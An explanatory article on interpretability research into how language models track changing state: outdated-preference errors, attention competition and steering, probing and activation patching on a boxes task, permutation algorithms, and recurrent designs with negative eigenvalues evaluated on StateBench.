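*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* uses ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 conversations, to test whether models can disregard information that no longer applies. When Qwen2.5-7B made mistakes about changing preferences, it mostly gave outdated values in free answers, but not in multiple choice. On 783 questions, it gave 197 outdated values as free answers and about 67 as multiple-choice answers, although its accuracy was similar in the two formats (69.3% and 70.9%).

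Outdated values made up about 82% of the wrong free answers, but a tester who saw only the multiple-choice results might conclude that they were a minor problem. The 82% figure is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o classified most of the free answers. If it mislabeled 20 of them, the true share could be anywhere from 74% to 90%.

### Why a model might choose an outdated value

Guo and colleagues tested whether models that give an outdated value have lost the current one by the time they answer. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a model's internal activations, on the original preference conversations at the point where the model starts its answer. When the model was about to give an outdated value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on shuffled labels gave at most 6%.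 The current value was still readable, although this doesn't prove that the model was using it.

According to the researchers, the model selects the wrong value through *attention*, which is how a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the tokens according to those weights.

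To measure the competition, the researchers add up a head's weights on the outdated assignments (A_old) and its weight on the current one (A_current):

outdated share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

The weight of a token is proportional to e raised to its score, so several weak competitors can add up to more than one strong one. Suppose the current value has a score of 2 and each outdated value has a score of 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the weights are:

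| Outdated values | Weight on the current value | Outdated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% |

The current value's score never changes, but from three outdated values on, it gets less than half of the weight.

This can't be the whole explanation. With four outdated values, each outdated value has a weight of only 15%, so the current value still has the largest weight. The experiments always took the model's most likely next token, so the model would still be right if its answer depended only on these weights. Either one outdated value must score higher than the current one, or later layers must change the result.

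The first of these can happen because of how models represent position. With rotary position encoding, a token's attention score rises and falls in waves as its distance from the question grows. If a single wave repeats every ten tokens, and the current value is one token back and an outdated value is five tokens back, the current value gets about six times as much weight. Adding five tokens between these values and the question changes the distances to six and ten, and the outdated value then gets about six times as much weight. This example shows that a more recent value isn't guaranteed more attention, but real heads combine many waves, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

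In Pythia-160M, a very small model, one head gave an average of 40% of its attention to the current value and 60% to the outdated ones on 48 prompts that the model got wrong. The outdated value with the most attention got slightly more than the current one.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the outdated share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an outdated value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance. Qwen's higher share may partly reflect the type of conversation, because 507 of its 589 outdated answers came from conversations with the ambiguous "still thinking about" remark, while most of its correct answers came from conversations without it. Some of the outdated answers may also be reasonable readings of the remark.

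A separate experiment on the simple overwrite prompts avoids this ambiguity. The researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, which gave a matching version of each prompt that the model got right. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention keys of the outdated assignments, which help determine how much attention those assignments receive, closed 49% of the gap between the two runs. Copying the key of the current assignment made the result worse. This is better evidence that competition from outdated values causes the error, at least in this model.

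### Redirecting attention

If attention to outdated values causes the mistake, shifting that attention should change the answer. Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens in selected heads and subtracted β from those of the outdated values. In the example with four outdated values, β = 1 would raise the current value's weight from 40% to 83%.

They chose the heads and settings on some of the preference conversations and tested them on 960 others. For most models, they adjusted β to each prompt. They also tried simply adding a reminder of the current value before the question:

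| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The first four models improved greatly and kept at least 98% of their previously correct answers. Choosing heads at random didn't help, and shifting attention the other way lowered accuracy. So in these models, attention to the competing values can determine the answer. The method had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B, but that model was tested with the simpler version, which uses the same β for every prompt.

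The test conversations include the ambiguous remarks, so some of the corrected answers may not have been real mistakes. A more basic problem with using the method as a practical fix is that a program must first find the current and outdated values in the conversation, and it could then answer the question itself.

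## Looking inside the model

A model that correctly lists the contents of a box may have updated a record of every box after each sentence, or it may have picked out the relevant sentences only after reaching the question. Both methods give the same answer, so to distinguish them researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Researchers mostly use two methods. A probe, the kind of classifier described in the previous section, can show that the activations contain a fact, such as which box holds the apple, but not that the model uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses that fact. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

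### No running record of the boxes

Tang and colleagues applied probes to the boxes task at the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the", the last token before the answer. One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 objects. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. The accuracies below cover only objects that the prompt mentions, because "not present" is the right answer for nearly all the others.

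| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best accuracy, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Where each object is | About 12% | Below 30% |
| Whether each object is in the queried box | 50% | About 89% |

This is the main evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models gather the facts about a box only when asked about it. The contrast is somewhat smaller than the two accuracies suggest, because choosing among eight answers is harder than choosing between two. The probes for the queried box also made many errors. They found 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were correct.

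The model could instead spread the record over the prompt, with each operation's tokens holding the new contents of the box it changed. Tang and colleagues tested this by training probes on the box number in each operation. Accuracy was 88%, but mostly because an object is rarely in any particular box. The probes detected only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and 87% of the objects they reported were not there.

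A third possibility is that the model applies the relevant operations only after reading the question, one layer after another. The box's earlier contents would then become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, the earlier and final contents became readable at about the same layers, so the models seem to combine the operations in parallel.

These models were not good at the task. With the plain prompts used for probing, CodeLlama listed a box's contents correctly in only 1% to 23% of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama did so in 26% to 56% of cases, and in 57% to 91% when the prompt included two worked examples. The comparison of layers used only problems that the models got right, which makes their low accuracy less of a concern, but a model that tracked boxes reliably might still work differently.

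### How the models add and remove objects

Suppose the peach starts in Box 1 and a later sentence puts the watch there too. By patching one group of attention heads at a time, Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama finds the watch:

1. When the model reads "Put the watch into Box 1", some heads link the watch to Box 1.
2. When the question mentions Box 1, other heads look back to the earlier mention and pick up the watch's position in the prompt.
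3. At the last token, a third group passes this position on.
4. Heads in later layers look up that position and copy the word they find there.

The heads in the middle of this chain pass on an object's position in the text, not its name. In one test, the original prompt put the apple and the photo in Box 1. The researchers patched in activations from a second prompt, where Box 1's objects appeared at different positions. The model then named the jade and the map, which were at those positions in the original prompt but in other boxes.

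The model finds the peach in much the same way, from the sentence describing the initial contents. This process doesn't compute a new list of what Box 1 contains, which may be why CodeLlama often listed the original objects or the added ones but rarely both. Its first word was right 91% of the time, but its complete list only 19%.

Removal requires something different, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the prompt mentions. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of possible answers with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt but raised the jar's score least, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell, but by less, when the question was about a different box.

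Probes could read a "removed" tag at both the word "jar" and the box number. When the researchers erased the tag at "jar", the model named the jar again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference. So the tag that affects the answer is attached to the jar in general, not to the jar in Box 2. This is harmless in the original dataset because each object exists only once.

The researchers predicted that such a tag would cause mistakes on three kinds of problem that the dataset doesn't contain. They wrote 300 of each and counted how often the model wrongly left out the removed object. Then they took the failures and erased the tag to see whether the object came back:

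| Problem | Model | Wrongly left out | Fixed by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
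| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill problem is the fairest test. The hat problem is less fair because removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is an odd instruction, and a reader might assume the writer meant the hat in Box 3. Putting the peach back shows another weakness of the tag, which records a removal but not whether it came before or after something else. Erasing the tag doesn't supply the missing order, which probably explains why it helped CodeLlama so little there. Llama failed this test at most four times, so we can infer almost nothing from its 50%.

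The repair rates are also optimistic, because they come from whichever layer worked best. A program that applied the repair would need a way to identify which removals to ignore, since erasing every tag would bring back objects that really are gone. The predictions are more useful than the repair, because anyone can add these three kinds of problem to a benchmark, even to test models whose activations they can't see.

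### Two ways to combine permutations

Li and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models, most of them small, that they had trained to track state. The training data was a million lists of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. After each reordering, the model had to give the current arrangement.

The researchers found two methods but no sign of the most obvious one, which is to apply one reordering per layer. That method would limit a twelve-layer model to about a dozen reorderings.

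The **associative algorithm** is the pairing method described earlier, in which the model combines neighbouring reorderings before it knows the arrangement they apply to. Here is how that works for four swaps, starting from red, green, blue in slots A, B and C:

| Stage | What the model has computed |
|---|---|
| Input | Swap A and B; swap B and C; swap A and B; swap B and C |
| After one round | Move everything one place left; move everything one place left |
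| After two rounds | Move everything two places left |
| Result | Blue, red, green |

(An item that moves left from slot A goes to slot C.) This method gives the same result as applying the swaps one at a time, but it computes the arrangement after four swaps without first computing the arrangement after three. Seven rounds are enough for 100 swaps.

In the **parity-associative algorithm**, the model first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. Four is even, which leaves three of the six arrangements: red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green. The model then combines neighbouring reorderings to determine which of the three is correct. On lists of three objects, a probe on the early layers of such a model gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had so far computed only whether the number was even or odd. These models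 also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to reorderings equivalent to an odd number of swaps, which the models that used the associative algorithm did not have.

Patching supports this account. The researchers ran each model on two lists that differed only in the first reordering, then copied activations from the beginning of one list into the run on the other. Copying a short stretch was enough to change the final answer in the early layers, but they had to copy much longer stretches in deeper layers because the model had already merged the first reordering with many later ones.

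Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on lists up to about the length of their training lists, then failed abruptly on longer ones. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the parity-associative models did. The parity-associative models could still distinguish even from odd at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong.

Changing only the order of the training examples could change which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch mostly learned the other. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Two models of the same design can therefore have the same score on short lists but fail at different lengths because they learned different algorithms.

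### Why the two studies differ

Li and colleagues found models that combine operations layer by layer. Tang and colleagues did not, and they suspect the reason is the wording of the boxes task, whose sentences name the objects they affect. A reordering such as 42315 does not name an object that a model could look up later.

The training was also very different, which may matter just as much. Li and colleagues showed their models the right arrangement after every step, which rewards a method that works for all positions at once. Tang and colleagues used ready-made models and asked about a single box at the end. To separate the two explanations, one could train a model on the boxes task with the contents of every box as the target after each operation. If it then combined operations layer by layer, the wording would not be the main reason for the difference.

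The studies agree that the transformers they examined don't update a state from one operation to the next. This fits the design of transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, have no memory that they rewrite after each token.

### A memory that the model rewrites

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that has already come up in connection with StateBench, stores its memory in a matrix S. After reading token t, it computes

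Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The *key* k is a vector of length 1 that works like an address, and v is the new value to store there. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The write strength β sets how much to change the value stored at k. If α and β are both 1, the network overwrites the old value at k with v.

A swap needs a larger β. Suppose two rows of the memory hold 3 and 8, the key is (1, −1)/√2, the new value is zero and α is 1. The update then gives:

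| β | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |

With β = 1, both rows contain the average and the original numbers are lost. With β = 2, the rows trade places.

An *eigenvalue* of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it doesn't otherwise change. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves vectors perpendicular to k unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. If β is between 0 and 1, neither eigenvalue can be negative. Letting β go up to 2 allows eigenvalues as low as −1.

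*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) shows why negative eigenvalues matter even for tracking a single light switch. If 0 means off and 1 means on, the network can flip the switch by replacing the state h with 1 − h, which multiplies h by −1 and adds 1. If the factor multiplying h is zero or positive, repeated flips can only push the state steadily in one direction or let it settle, so after enough flips the state no longer shows whether their number was odd or even. The paper proves that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't solve this problem at every length if all its eigenvalues are real and nonnegative. In its experiments, simple networks trained on at most 40 bits scored at chance on sequences of up to 256 bits without negative eigenvalues and perfectly with them. Allowing negative eigenvalues also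 didn't disrupt ordinary language training in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Training on StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares these designs in the training runs described earlier, which used models with 275 million parameters. Hybrid models alternate between attention layers and Gated DeltaNet layers. On the swap problems, the results were:

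| Design | Up to 256 assignments | Longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not fully learned | Failed |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Learned | Failed as soon as they exceeded the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, with negative eigenvalues | Learned | Accurate up to about ten times the training length |
| Hybrid | Similar to Gated DeltaNet | Went further with negative eigenvalues |

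The transformers failed even at lengths they had trained on, which is surprising because the theoretical limit on transformers concerns arbitrarily long sequences. They may have had too few layers for 256 assignments, or training may not have found a solution that exists. Sorting the training problems from less to more sensitive slightly helped one version of the transformer and made no real difference to the other designs.

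One result seems to contradict the proof by Grazzi and colleagues. Without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet still solved self-update problems with up to 64,000 assignments, although these include counters that wrap round. The StateBench paper points out that the proof assumes exact multiplication, while real computers round. It gives this example, which rounds every product to two decimal places:

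| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| New value | 0.36 × first + 0.48 × second | 0.48 × first + 0.64 × second |
| After one step | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| After two steps | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The pair alternates forever, although the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Without rounding, the pair would stop changing after the first step. This shows that such a network can alternate, but not that the trained models use the same mechanism.

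### Models trained on ordinary text

A suitable design doesn't by itself make a model track state. Olmo-3-Hybrid is one of the two Olmo models that scored at chance on StateBench's swap problems. It has Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, but its developers trained it on ordinary text and code. Smaller models with the same kinds of layers also scored at chance. These scores are from each model's best text format, so an awkward format probably doesn't explain them.

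The hybrids that learned swaps directly had only 275 million parameters, so the much larger Olmo-3-Hybrid is big enough to track swaps. It more likely does poorly because ordinary training did too little to make it use its memory for swaps, or taught it to track them only in forms that StateBench doesn't use.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, looked at what kind of text could teach this. They turned permutations into logs of a Python session, in which occasional print commands reveal part of the state:

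```python
>>> a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
3
```

The model learns by predicting the next token, as ordinary language models do. To predict the 3, it has to track the effect of the swaps. If every print command showed all five variables, the model would not need anything before the latest print command.

The researchers trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch, using logs of up to 64 commands with up to eight between reveals. A single command could rearrange all five variables at once. DeltaNet, which uses the update above without the gate α, learned the task when it could have negative eigenvalues. It stayed accurate on logs of 128 commands with 16 between reveals in all five training runs. Neither the transformer nor DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues learned the task reliably.

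They also trained an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on logs of 64 commands. It learned simple swaps when reveals were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between reveals grew from one command to four. It didn't learn arbitrary rearrangements.

The successful DeltaNet appears to keep a running state. In layer 12, one of the eight heads set β close to 2 for most of its updates, which no other head in the network did consistently. Siems and colleagues then scaled down β in each head of that layer in turn, so that the head's eigenvalues could no longer be negative. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this to the unusual head but didn't change when they did it to the others.

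These logs show every operation, which real code often doesn't. A program might swap `b` and `c` only if a random number is below 0.5. Suppose `b` holds 2 and `c` holds 3 before such a line, and the program then prints 2 for `b`. The swap can't have happened, so `c` still holds 3. A linear recurrent network that stores probabilities in the most natural way would keep a weight of only 0.5 on that fact, because it can't rescale its memory after the print. If the same two lines repeat 20 times, the weight shrinks to about one millionth, and with enough repeats it rounds to zero. This mathematical argument covers only two ways of storing the probabilities, and a trained network might use another.

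### Why frontier models may work differently

The largest model studied with probes and patching is Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. The others range from CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, down to models small enough to train for a single experiment. None of these experiments covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. StateBench includes some newer commercial models, but only their answers, not their activations.

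The models in these experiments also had to work out the state without writing intermediate steps. A reasoning model that writes out its steps can handle one operation at a time, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the 2,048-handoff logs. Looking up a position and copying its contents, as CodeLlama does with boxes, would be enough for one such step.

Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps help because they divide a long prompt into stretches too short for the tags to fade. Their results give this only limited support. The "removed" tag at the box number faded with each further operation, but erasing it there had no effect on the answer. The tag at the object's name affected the answer, but it stayed about equally strong throughout the prompt.
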